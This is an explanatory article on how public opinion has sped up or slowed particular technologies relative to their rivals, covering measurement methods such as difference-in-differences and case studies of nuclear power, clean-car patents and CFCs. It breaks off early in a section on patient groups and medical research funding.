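# How public opinion has sped up or slowed specific technologies relative to their rivals

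## What it means to speed up or slow a technology relative to its rivals

Technologies that do the same job, such as solar farms and gas plants or genetically modified and conventional maize seed, compete for some of the same money, buyers and researchers. Physics and cost largely determine which ones succeed, but public approval can also affect the outcome. Voters can press governments to fund one line of research and withhold money from another, shoppers can refuse to buy a product, and residents can challenge a power station in court. Any of these may change how fast a technology improves as well as how widely people use it.

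The relative pace of a technology is how fast it advances compared with a named rival, or with a technology that protects people from it. A slump in research after a public backlash doesn't prove that the backlash slowed the technology. The slump might have happened anyway, and the researchers who left might have continued similar work elsewhere.

### Opinion, attention and opposition

Public opinion here means what the general public tells pollsters it favours or opposes. Issue attention is how much the public and the press care about an issue at a given time. Either can change without the other. Most people may tell a pollster that they dislike a technology and then not think about it again for years, so a politician loses little by ignoring them. After an accident, attention can jump while the balance of opinion hardly changes.

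Organised opposition is action by groups against a technology through protest, lawsuits, lobbying or boycotts, whether or not a majority agrees with them. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, and *Differential Technology Development* attributes the ban largely to lobbying by the dairy industry. Established industries often claim to be defending the public interest when they lobby against a technology, so a ban alone is poor evidence of public opinion.

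### Research and deployment

Shoppers can refuse a product while laboratory work on it continues, but research can also decline while a technology stays in wide use, as happened with recreational drugs. They have been illegal in most places for decades, and people still make and use them widely. According to Sandberg, scientific research into them fell drastically and has begun to recover for psychedelics as attitudes have shifted. Sandberg concludes that bans generally harm research and commercial development more than the technology itself. Researchers work openly for organisations that try to obey the law, and they depend on the rest of society for funding and prestige, whereas criminals already break the law. Drugs are an extreme case, since few other technologies have a black market to sustain them.

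Obstacles to deploying a technology can also slow research on it. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) suggests that opponents of nuclear power stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology without a legal ban, by making development so expensive that engineers explored far fewer of the possible designs. Nielsen considers this plausible but does not measure the effect.

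### Differential technological development

Some people want to change the relative pace of technologies on purpose. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that technologies with large commercial potential are hard to ban. With many independent states and limited surveillance, someone will break the ban. Some violations may be tolerable for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single one could be fatal for a technology such as tiny machines that copy themselves. People can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that would mean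 speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

On this view, delaying a dangerous technology is worthwhile even if it eventually arrives, provided that protection against it arrives first. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) illustrates this with a small model. A technology is in either a bad state or a good one, and moves from bad to good at a rate λ(l, t), where l is the scale of use and t is time. The rate never rises with l and may fall, because harms are harder to repair once a technology is widely used. Scaling up slowly therefore gives people time to learn more about the risks and to mitigate them while that is still comparatively easy.

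Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg turned the idea into a principle for research policy in a 2022 preprint, *Differential technology development*, and renamed it in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Their main example is low-emission energy. In their terms, a coal plant is a risk-increasing technology, and a solar panel is a substitute because it gives similar benefits at less risk. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does by cutting a fossil-fuel plant's emissions. A defensive technology limits the damage without changing the risky technology, and a sea wall would be an example.

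Substitutes are rivals in the ordinary commercial sense, but protective technologies (safety and defensive technologies) can depend on the technologies they protect against. Carbon capture, for example, needs a plant to be fitted to, so whatever slows a risky technology may also slow its protection. AI safety research, which makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, may likewise depend on AI capabilities research, which makes them able to do more.

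Solar power also shows why timing can matter so much. The price of a solar module has dropped by about 20% for every doubling of the total number shipped, according to Sandberg's chapter. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price to about 11% of the original. Early sales make later panels cheaper, which brings more sales, so a push from buyers or governments compounds over time, and a setback presumably would too.

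Sandbrink and colleagues say that the strategy requires people to foresee or identify what a technology will do and to change when it arrives relative to others. They find that both are sometimes possible. Nielsen is more doubtful that people can tell what a technology will do. Many analysts thought that the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed, though it looked defensive, would make an American first strike more likely. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting because it would help with other dangers such as nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify work on it that way. Even experts with every reason to pay attention have made this mistake. Sandberg recounts that Soviet military censors saw no reason to hold back Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, which American engineers then used for the stealth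 bomber.

The public has to make the same judgement with less information, and its pressure can slow the safer technology relative to the more dangerous one as easily as the other way round.

Speeding up protective technologies is probably easier politically than slowing risky ones. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis argues that people generally like new technology and funding, so attempts to restrict them meet more resistance than attempts to add something useful. Sandberg agrees and adds that nearly everyone able to build a risky technology must consent to slowing it, whereas one willing funder is enough to start a protective project.

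### Measuring an R&D trajectory

The path of research and development over time, or R&D trajectory, leaves several kinds of trace. All of them are incomplete.

- Papers show what researchers publish. They miss classified work and much of what companies do, and they often appear a year or more after the work itself.
- Citations, which count how often later papers refer to an earlier one, give some idea of influence. They take years to build up, so recent work looks weak, and habits of citation differ between fields.
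- Patents cover commercial invention, but firms keep some inventions as trade secrets and patent others mainly to block competitors. Governments hide a few more. The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1952 allows secrecy orders on patents that could harm national security, and Sandberg reports that these reduced follow-on invention even when officials later lifted them.
- Field trials leave a clear record wherever the law requires a permit. They miss the laboratory stage, and a fall in one country may only mean that companies have moved their trials to another.
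- Budgets show effort, not results, and they depend on what the accountants include. Daniel Wilson (2009), in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, a study of American tax credits for R&D, notes that the official survey covers late-stage product development while the tax definition excludes it. Figures for small states are often missing because of disclosure rules.
- Products come last. Their number depends on approvals and sales as well as research, and it leaves out everything that companies abandoned on the way.

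A backlash can show up in one of these measures and not in another. If a legislature cuts a research budget, the number of papers may keep rising for some years because old grants are still funding work. A boycott will affect products well before it affects patents, if it affects patents at all. So a claim that the public "slowed research" means little unless it specifies the measure and the dates.

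### Relative pace in numbers

Let A be a technology that the public has turned against and B its rival. On any one measure,

relative pace = (A after ÷ A before) ÷ (B after ÷ B before)

Suppose that A's inventors filed 100 patents a year before the backlash and 120 a year some time after it, while B's went from 100 to 200. A grew by a factor of 1.2 and B by a factor of 2, and 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6. Any result below 1 means that A has fallen relative to B, which someone who looked only at A's 20% growth would miss.

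Very different histories can produce the same ratio, though, so the raw figures need to appear beside it. A would also score 0.6 if its patents had dropped to 60 while B's stayed at 100.

The figure of 0.6 also does not show that the backlash slowed A. Showing that requires the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to A without the change in opinion. Nobody can observe this, so economists usually estimate it from a comparison group. Their most common method is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design. Quasi-experimental designs look for cause and effect without a randomised experiment. The simplest form of difference-in-differences needs two groups and two periods, which the patent figures provide. B's annual patents rose by 100, while A's rose by 20,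 to 120. If A's had also risen by 100, they would have reached 200, so the estimated effect of the backlash is 20 − 100 = −80 patents a year.

This method assumes that A and B would have moved in parallel if the public had not turned against A. Researchers usually check whether the two moved together beforehand. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that this check cannot prove the assumption, because two trends may match for years and then diverge for an unrelated reason. If B's engineers had found a much cheaper material in the same year that the protests against A began, B would have pulled ahead even without the protests, but the method would attribute the whole gap to public opinion.

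The estimated effect also depends on whether "parallel" means equal growth in number or in percentage. In the example both technologies started at 100 patents a year, so adding 100 and doubling are the same. Suppose A had instead started at 50 and still reached 120. If A should have added 100 like B, it should have reached 150, and the backlash reduced its output by 30 patents a year. If A should have doubled like B, it should have reached only 100, and it did 20% better than expected. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) studies when this choice matters, and *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) says that it changes the estimate in most applications. The relative-pace formula compares percentage growth. It is difference-in-differences on logarithms, converted back into a ratio, and it suits technologies of unequal size better as long as percentage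 growth is the fair comparison.

### When blocked work moves to the rival

Displacement happens when blocked work moves to another country, funder, company or technology. This is a particular problem when the work moves from A to B, because B then no longer shows what would have happened without the backlash.

Suppose both technologies would have reached 160 patents a year if the public had stayed calm. The backlash drives researchers who would have produced 40 of A's patents to B, where they produce 40 instead. A ends at 120 and B at 200, as before. The true effect on A is −40, but difference-in-differences still gives −80 because it counts the 40 patents both as A's loss and as B's gain. Kyle Butts's *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) shows that, in general, when a treatment spills over onto the comparison group, the estimate errs in the opposite direction to the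 spillover. B gained 40, so the estimate for A is 40 too low.

The ratio of 0.6 is less misleading. Without the backlash it would have been 1, so opinion did cause the whole gap between A and B. But the ratio doesn't show that A lost a quarter of its own patents (120 instead of 160), or that A and B together produced 320 patents a year either way. The gap may be what matters to someone who wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, but in this example the backlash did not reduce research overall.

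Shoppers do the same thing on a small scale. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) gives the example of California raising its cigarette tax. Some smokers will then buy in Nevada, which makes Nevada's sales a misleading baseline. Research also moves between states. Wilson used figures for American states from 1981 to 2004 and found that when a state's tax credits cut the cost of R&D by 1%, companies there eventually did about 2.5% more of it, but that R&D in the state fell by about 2.5% when costs in other states fell by 1%. Wilson concluded that nearly all of the gain came from other states. The out-of-state estimates have wide margins of error, but a study that compared a generous state with its neighbours and ignored the movement between them would have greatly overstated the policy's effect.

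Spillovers can also hurt the rival, as when an accident with one product frightens people off related products. If funders abandon B along with A, comparing the two will understate the damage to A.

One remedy is to choose a more distant comparison. Butts discusses two studies of the US Empowerment Zones, poor neighbourhoods where the government gave businesses incentives to settle. The study that used distant areas as its baseline found a significant fall in poverty. The one that used areas within 1,000 feet of the zones found no significant effect, perhaps because the benefits had crossed the boundary. With technologies, A's researchers are most likely to move to the rival that matters most for relative pace, so that rival is the worst baseline for measuring A's loss. A third technology that shares neither staff nor customers with A would be a cleaner baseline, but it will also resemble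 A less.

### Routes from opinion to research

Public opinion acts most directly through buyers, and even then it can either encourage or discourage research. *Consumers' risk perception, market demand, and firm innovation* explains that people who perceive more risk will pay more for safety, which rewards companies for developing safer products and discourages work on those that seem hazardous. *The worsening divergence of biotechnology* adds that a bad reputation is hard to lose in a risk-averse society, even as evidence of safety accumulates, and gives engineered crops in the European Union as an example. Public opinion also acts less directly, through officials, courts, scientists or funders.

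| Route | How a change in opinion can reach research |
|---|---|
| Buyers | Customers avoid a product or seek out a safer one, and companies move their research budgets after them. |
| Research money | Legislatures, agencies and charities start paying for a field or stop. |
| Market approvals | Regulators delay or refuse permission to sell, so companies expect less from further research. |
| Building permits | Protests and lawsuits make construction slower and dearer, and engineers get to try fewer designs. |
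| Permission to experiment | Authorities, or scientists themselves, restrict certain experiments or halt them for a time. |
| Government purchasing | Armies, police forces and other public bodies place orders that pay for development, or cancel them. |
| Safety funding | Fear of an accident brings in money for research on how to prevent one. |

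## How public opinion reaches the people who decide

People can influence research directly through what they buy, but most other routes from opinion to research depend on someone acting on the public's behalf, such as a minister, a judge, a regulator or the head of a research fund. Usually a trigger event (an accident, scandal or discovery that suddenly raises attention) or a campaign gets people to notice the technology. They form an opinion, someone with power over the work acts on it, and researchers and investors change their plans.

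Each of these four steps can fail. If each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen only about 24% of the time.

### Where the chain breaks

Many events never reach the general public. In 1975 American geneticists who had halted some of their own experiments met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers. In *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology*, the social psychologist Martin Bauer (1995) judges that the meeting had little impact on Europeans. Public attention also tends to come late. Bauer estimates that public controversy in Europe began about 20 years after the first innovations in nuclear energy, 12 to 15 years after those in computing and 8 to 10 years after those in biotechnology. The delay has shrunk, but even eight years gives companies and governments time to invest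 in a technology.

Attention may also leave opinion unchanged. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) covers 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters asked more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, opinion moved by less than six percentage points, roughly the smallest change that sampling error cannot easily explain. Nearly half of the significant changes were smaller than ten points. People may also draw an unexpected lesson from an event. The Chernobyl disaster was a strong reason to design reactors responsibly, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

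Someone then has to act, and that is easiest at a veto point, a stage at which one body can stop a project. Austrian voters had one in 1978, when a referendum kept the nuclear plant at Zwentendorf from producing power. Regulators have another, and AI Impacts, a research group, argues that their incentives favour refusal. People blame a regulator who approves something harmful, but rarely one who turns down something useful. If the law requires nobody's permission, opponents first have to persuade a legislature to create a veto point.

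Research may continue elsewhere after a decision against a technology. Researchers and investors can also act before any official does. A company that expects protests may cancel a project that most of the public has never heard of, and scientists may avoid a subject because their colleagues disapprove. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, rose more than twentyfold in two years after someone within the profession, the editor of a major climate journal, broke a taboo on the subject.

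### How closely policy follows opinion

Political scientists have studied the link between opinion and policy in detail, often by comparing changes in the two. In *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens (2012) gives the example of whether the government spends less on space exploration after public support for that spending declines.

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, applied this test to 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22% and did not change in 33%. They could not classify the rest. When policy did change, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. The match was closer for large, lasting changes of opinion on issues that people cared about.

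This probably overstates the public's influence over technology, because pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, and many decisions about research never make the news.

Policy may also match average opinion because richer people want the same thing and have more influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to separate the influence of the two groups. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in US policy and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then estimated how adoption depended on support among middle-income people, support among the affluent (at the 90th percentile of income) and the positions of large interest groups. Going from the lowest to the highest level of support among the affluent raised the estimated chance of adoption by 76 percentage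 points, compared with three points for the same increase among middle-income people.

Bashir (2015) replied that the statistical model is prone to understate the influence of people in the middle. Another reply, *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that the affluent and the middle wanted the same outcome on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. This small advantage for the rich doesn't settle how much power business lobbies have, and Gilens and Page had found them influential too.

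Gilens and Page also found a bias towards the status quo, which may matter more for new technologies. Even when 80% of the public wanted a policy changed, the change happened only 43% of the time. This bias helps opponents of a technology that needs a licence or a public grant, but hurts opponents of one that companies are already free to sell.

### The public as a thermostat

Policy also affects opinion. Wlezien suggested in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) that when people tell a pollster they want "more" or "less" of something from the government, they are comparing what they want with what they already have:

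R = P* − P

The public's demand for more of a policy depends on the gap between the level people would like and the current level. That demand falls as the government supplies more, just as a thermostat turns the heating off once a room is warm enough. Wlezien tested this on American opinion about spending on defence and several social programmes, and found that demand for more spending fell after spending had gone up.

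Suppose safety inspections of some technology are at 60 on a scale and the public wants them at 100. Demand for more inspection is then 40. If the government raises inspections to 80, demand falls to 20, though nobody has changed their mind about how much inspection is right. A newspaper might report that as falling support for regulation. For the same reason, a backlash can lose force once a government has done something visible, even if the public still wants more. Demand falls this way only if people notice what the government has done, which seems less likely for an obscure technical rule than for a defence budget.

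### Why an intense minority can outweigh a mild majority

Polls count everyone equally, but politicians have reason to listen most to people who will act on their views. Suppose 600 voters mildly favour a technology and 300 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents would switch their vote over it, a politician risks losing 60 votes by backing the technology but only 12 by blocking it.

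Such differences in intensity often come from who gains and who loses. Residents near a proposed power station may fear for their health and the value of their homes. Customers elsewhere might each save only a little on electricity, so few of them will attend a planning hearing to support it. If a project has to pass several veto points, opponents can stop it by winning at any one of them.

A minority can sometimes delay a technology with little help from the public. Between 1975 and 1980, highly unionised staff kept computerised typesetting out of Fleet Street, then the centre of Britain's national press, according to Bauer's summary of work by Roderick Martin. The owners were divided, and they needed the staff to print their papers. New owners brought the technology in about ten years later.

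### Resistance as pain

Bauer compared nuclear power, computing and genetic engineering in the decades after 1945 and likened public resistance to technology to acute pain, whereas managers and engineers often treat it as ignorance or an obstacle. Pain makes a person notice that something is wrong and change what they are doing. Protest likewise alerts the people running a project to a fault, and they may then redirect the project instead of giving it up. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, pushed safety standards higher than the industry had planned, at great cost. Resistance has also led governments to set up institutions such as public hearings and formal assessments of new technologies.

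Bauer judged that resistance had been strongest against nuclear power and weakest against computing. Genetic engineering fell in between, though that controversy was still at an early stage in 1995.

| | Nuclear power | Computing | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice open to the public | Mostly yes or no | Many products and degrees of use | Many foods, but yes or no on field releases and patents |
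| Harm | Very large but unlikely | Small and common | Unknown, possibly large |
| Scale | Large, expensive plants | Small, cheap machines in many places | Small firms at first, later chemical companies |
| Main owner | Often the state | The state at first, then private companies | Mostly private companies |

People who disliked computers could use them at home for only a few tasks or not at all, so they had less need to organise than opponents of nuclear power, whose country either built plants or didn't. Bauer thought that a person was probably more likely to get a repetitive strain injury from using a computer than to be contaminated by nuclear fallout. But people respond more to the size of a possible disaster, and to how far anyone can control it, than to its probability, and they do not add up many small risks into one large one.

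The main exception fits this explanation. In the 1980s, West Germans mobilised on a large scale against a population census and a computer-readable identity card. The census was compulsory, so it was hard to avoid, whereas people could avoid a home computer by not buying one.

Even so, Bauer compares only three technologies and lists more than three differences between them, so the comparison can't show which differences mattered. Nuclear power, for example, also had a more secretive industry and a different public image. A general turn against technology is an unlikely explanation, because computers spread even as the share of West Germans who called technology "a good thing" fell from 72% in 1966 to 32% in 1984.

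The sociologist Ian Welsh reviewed Bauer's book in *Appeasing the Luddites* (Times Higher Education, 1996) and complained that the pain analogy "lacks elasticity". Welsh argued that the book concentrates on the effects of resistance and neglects why people resist, in particular whether they trust those in charge. Welsh also suggested that computing met relatively little resistance partly because computers are built into so many other systems that people blame something else when computers fail. If faulty software contributes to an accident at a nuclear plant, for example, the public responds to it as a nuclear accident.

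The analogy is also weak because someone with a sprained ankle both feels the pain and decides whether to keep walking, while the people who bear a technology's risks are often not the ones who profit from it. A company may find it cheaper to discredit the protesters than to fix the fault, and the protesters can be wrong about the fault. Bauer accepts that resistance can do damage, and he calls the argument speculative in *Towards a functional analysis of resistance*, the book's closing chapter. The argument is more useful as a reminder to look for changes of direction than as evidence that resistance improves technology.

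### When decision-makers shape opinion

Even if policy matched public opinion perfectly, the public might not be in charge, because politicians, companies and journalists all try to change what people think. In *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987), Page, Shapiro and Dempsey took 80 policy questions that pollsters had repeated after a few weeks or months, and compared the changes in the answers with what television news had broadcast in between. The news accounted for most of the change in opinion. Commentators and experts moved the public strongly towards their own position, popular presidents moved it somewhat, and unpopular presidents did not. Special interest groups tended to push opinion away from what they wanted.

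A popular president who has already decided to fund a technology might spend a year praising it and announce the money once the polls have improved. Because opinion would have shifted before the announcement, anyone comparing dates would conclude that the government had followed the public.

Companies describe a technology differently to different audiences. Bauer cites work by Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments regulate science, on how promoters presented biotechnology. They called it revolutionary when they were raising money. When they wanted to avoid new laws, they described it as a form of brewing and breeding, which existing rules covered. Hans-Mathias Kepplinger found that German press coverage of technology became more critical while the actual damage from technology was decreasing. He attributed this to a change in who became a journalist. If that is right, some of the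 hostility that later showed up in German polls may have started with journalists.

An accident can also alarm the public and officials at the same time. Ministers who cancel a programme a month later may have read the same engineers' report as the public, and might have cancelled it even if nobody had protested.

Page and Shapiro concluded in 1983 that opinion affects policy more than policy affects opinion. They called opinion a "proximate cause", meaning the last one before the decision, which leaves open who or what had changed opinion. Their study also covered American policy in general, but officials and companies have more room to shape opinion about a specialised technology, since most people start out knowing little about it.

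### What collections of cases can show

Some researchers have started with technologies that societies held back and asked what stopped them. For AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The project looked for cases where somebody had a strong incentive to go ahead but hesitated or refused. By AI Impacts' figures, geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of that amount, and challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month.

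AI Impacts concluded that social norms can hold back even technologies as valuable as these, especially when backed by enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules would have risked its standing with the medical profession, which might have hurt it more than a fine. Scientists have particular influence while a technology is young, because politicians and the public look to them to define what is acceptable. AI Impacts' biggest doubt is whether the temptation was as strong as the totals suggest. If a technology benefits everyone, no single company may gain enough to fight for it, and weak public opposition might then stop it.

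A search for precedents for protests against AI covers a wider set of cases, including geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and genetically modified crops. The author chose technologies that had drawn protests and had commercial or strategic backing and perceived dangers comparable to AI's. For each case, the author estimated how many percentage points the protests had added to the probability of the outcome. The estimates include 30 to 50 points for Europe's halt on approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out and 5 to 15 for Kazakhstan's decision to give up its nuclear weapons. The author, who had taken part in AI protests, made these personal judgements after two to four hours of reading on each case.

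Both collections can show that restraint is possible and suggest how it happens, but they can't show how often opposition works, because they leave out the technologies that went ahead despite it. Suppose governments restrain 10 of 100 technologies that people protest against, and 10 of another 100 that nobody protests against. The protests made no difference, yet a researcher who looked only at restrained technologies that had drawn protests would find ten apparent successes.

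The list may also be biased in the other direction. When opponents stop a technology early, people later tend to assume it was never viable, so some of the opponents' most complete successes may be missing.

Comparing one technology across many countries avoids part of the problem, because the comparison includes countries where resistance failed. In a study that Bauer summarises, Dieter Rucht compared the strength of resistance to nuclear power in sixteen countries with the gap between the capacity each country had planned and what it built. The effect of resistance varied with economic conditions, the attitudes of elites and the way each country made political decisions, so protests of similar strength could end in quite different nuclear programmes.

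## Public demand that speeds research: clean cars, spray cans and diseases

Buyers can speed up a technology as well as hold it back. The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from the car industry. In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) examined whether firms shifted their research from petrol and diesel engines to cleaner ones when people in their markets became more willing to pay for a cleaner environment.

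### Why greener buyers might change a carmaker's research

One person's driving makes almost no difference to the climate, but Aghion and colleagues assume that people feel guilty or embarrassed about their emissions and will pay extra for a cleaner car. If an invention cuts a car's emissions by a factor of γ, buyers will pay γ^δ times as much for the new car as for the old one, where δ is the strength of this feeling. When δ is zero, they pay nothing extra, so no firm has a commercial reason to invent the cleaner car.

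In the model, two firms start out with equally clean cars and one of them gets a chance to do research. If the research succeeds, that firm can charge the higher price and take the whole market, and a share 1 − 1/γ^δ of its revenue is profit. If it fails, the firms stay level. They then earn nothing if they compete fully on price, but if they collude perfectly each earns half of what a successful inventor would have made. Failure therefore costs a firm more in a competitive market, which makes research more worthwhile. The firm's best choice of research effort, expressed as its chance of success, is

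z = (Δ ÷ κ) × (1 − 1 ÷ γ^δ)

where Δ runs from 0.5 (perfect collusion) to 1 (full competition) and κ is the difficulty of the research.

Suppose an invention halves emissions and κ is 0.5. If buyers will pay 7% more for the cleaner car, the chance of success is about 13% under full competition and 7% under collusion. If δ doubles, so that buyers will pay 15% more, the chances rise to 26% and 13%. The same change in opinion adds twice as much research when the firms compete as when they collude.

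### What the patents showed

To test this, Aghion and colleagues compared 7,060 firms' patents from 1998–2002 with their patents from 2008–2012. They counted an invention once even if a firm had patented it in several countries. They classed inventions for electric and hydrogen cars, including batteries, as "clean" and those for the internal combustion engine as "dirty", and left out inventions that fitted neither group.

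The data on attitudes came from two international surveys, which asked people in 25 countries whether they would accept higher taxes, pay higher prices or give up income for the environment. The economists estimated each firm's exposure to changes in these attitudes. They lacked sales figures by country, so they weighted each country by the share of the firm's patents filed there in earlier decades. For example, if a firm had filed 60% of its patents in Germany and 40% in the United States, and the index of green attitudes rose by 0.5 in Germany and fell by 0.5 in the United States, the firm's exposure rose by 0.1.

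The study's main outcome is close to the logarithm of the relative-pace ratio. When a firm's exposure to green attitudes rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), its clean patents grew about 16% more than its dirty ones. In markets where competition was one standard deviation stronger than average, the figure was 20%. A little over half of the effect came from extra clean patents and the rest from fewer dirty ones.

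Green attitudes weakened in most of the 25 countries between 2000 and 2010, by 0.78 standard deviations on average. The economists' estimates imply that if attitudes recovered by that much and competition increased slightly, the clean share of patents would rise by 5.4 percentage points, about as much as if fuel prices rose by 17% worldwide. Nearly all of the increase would come from the change in attitudes.

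But because green attitudes weakened in that decade, they can't explain its rise in clean patents, even though they do seem to affect such patents. The average firm's clean inventions rose from 0.78 to 3.2 per five-year period, while its dirty ones fell from 4.3 to 3.2, so the ratio of clean to dirty inventions rose about 5.5-fold. The economists estimate that changes in attitudes and competition together slightly reduced the clean share, while a doubling of fuel prices explains most of its rise and stricter environmental policy nearly all of the rest.

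### Did the buyers cause it?

The estimate comes from differences between firms. A firm that has sold mainly in countries that turned greener should have moved further towards clean research than a similar firm that has sold mainly elsewhere. The economists looked at changes within each firm, so a lasting talent for batteries can't explain the result. They measured each firm's exposure to different countries by where it had filed older patents, because a firm with a new electric car might start filing in greener countries. They also adjusted for fuel prices, environmental policy, income, population and industry. Finally, they adjusted for the country of a firm's headquarters, because a successful national carmaker might make people at home keener on clean cars.

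The data cover thousands of firms but only 25 national changes in attitude, so anything else that changed in the greener countries could distort the result. Expected policy is a plausible example. People who say they would accept higher green taxes may also vote for them, and a carmaker might invest in batteries because it expects a new law, whatever its customers want. Opinion would still be the cause, but it would have worked through governments. Adjusting for existing policies would not remove the effect of expected ones.

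The result is also weaker when the economists treat each firm's patents in each country separately, which avoids having to estimate exposure. Clean patents grew more where attitudes had become greener, but so did dirty ones. At an average level of competition, the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance, though it was still larger where competition was stronger, as the model predicts. The evidence that buyers can shift research towards a rival technology is therefore reasonably good, but the figure of 16% is much less certain.

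### Spray cans before the ban

American shoppers had turned against aerosol cans much faster in the 1970s. Most of the cans used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, to push out hairspray and deodorant. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light.

World use of these gases had been growing by about 10% a year. According to the magazine Resources, it fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975 "because of adverse publicity", and the entire fall took place in the United States. Americans accounted for about half of world use, so their use must have fallen by roughly 30%. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) that American CFC releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about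 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41%.

Most of this happened without a federal ban. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission voted three to two against banning CFCs from aerosols. Federal agencies announced plans for a phase-out only in late 1976, and manufacturers could keep making CFCs for most sprays until October 1978. Some of the 1977 figure probably reflects companies preparing for the ban, so the fall in 1975 is better evidence of what buyers did.

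Even that drop had other possible causes. The United States was in recession until early 1975, but so were other rich countries, and their CFC use did not fall. Companies could also see regulation coming. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, about a dozen states considered bills, and a federal task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger. Johnson Wax (now SC Johnson), a large household-products maker, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. The company attributes the decision to its chief executive's view of the science, not to lost sales. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a history of DuPont's part in the dispute, give more weight to consumers and judge that the market moved faster than politicians did.

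Producers could respond quickly because they already had substitutes that required little research. Hydrocarbon gases were cheaper than CFCs, though flammable. Compressed gases worked but lost pressure as the can emptied, and hand pumps gave a coarser spray. People could also buy roll-on deodorant. The boycott changed what people bought, but there is little sign that it produced new technology. It may even have prevented some, since Maxwell and Briscoe report that the market and regulators moved too fast for DuPont to bring out a propellant that did less harm to ozone.

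### Refrigerators and the Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators and air conditioners also used CFCs, but substitutes for them were not ready. DuPont had identified several by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. By then the public had lost interest, much as the thermostat model would predict after a visible ban on spray cans. Scientists had also lowered their estimates of the damage, and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. The boycott had meanwhile left American producers with spare capacity, which held down the price of CFCs and presumably made expensive substitutes even harder to sell. European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

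Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes for CFCs. The number stayed low and flat until 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, and then climbed steeply. This suggests that a decade of worry about ozone had not started a research effort on the harder problem of replacing CFCs in cooling, foams and solvents, which is what these substitutes were for. The count doesn't show whether anyone was inventing better spray pumps.

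Dugoua estimated the treaty's effect by comparing the substitutes with industrial pollutants that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. Difference-in-differences gave an increase in patents of about 400%. A second method, which compared the substitutes with a weighted mix of the pollutants, gave about 135%. For the second method only, Dugoua counted a patent once even if it mentioned several substitutes. The estimates include the effects of later amendments and national laws as well as the original treaty.

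Pressure from shoppers was probably not the main cause of the surge in patents, although pictures of the ozone hole over Antarctica were alarming people at about the same time. Dugoua checked six of the substitutes that had only industrial uses, such as large chillers and precision cleaning, where shoppers would never encounter them. Patents on almost all of these rose sharply too. Patents on substitutes in consumer products rose more, but that gap disappeared after an adjustment for differences in the patents' subject matter.

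Public alarm may still have helped bring about the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the ozone hole broke a political deadlock, and that DuPont supported international limits partly because CFCs had become only marginally profitable while substitutes promised higher margins. If they are right, the boycott of the 1970s helped research ten years later by weakening the CFC business that had held it back. Their account is an interpretation of one company's motives, and nobody has measured how much the boycott contributed.

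### Patients and research money

People who want a new medical technology often depend on a government to pay for the research. Voters occasionally approve the funding themselves, as Californians did for stem cell research in 2004, but much of the pressure comes from groups of patients and their families.

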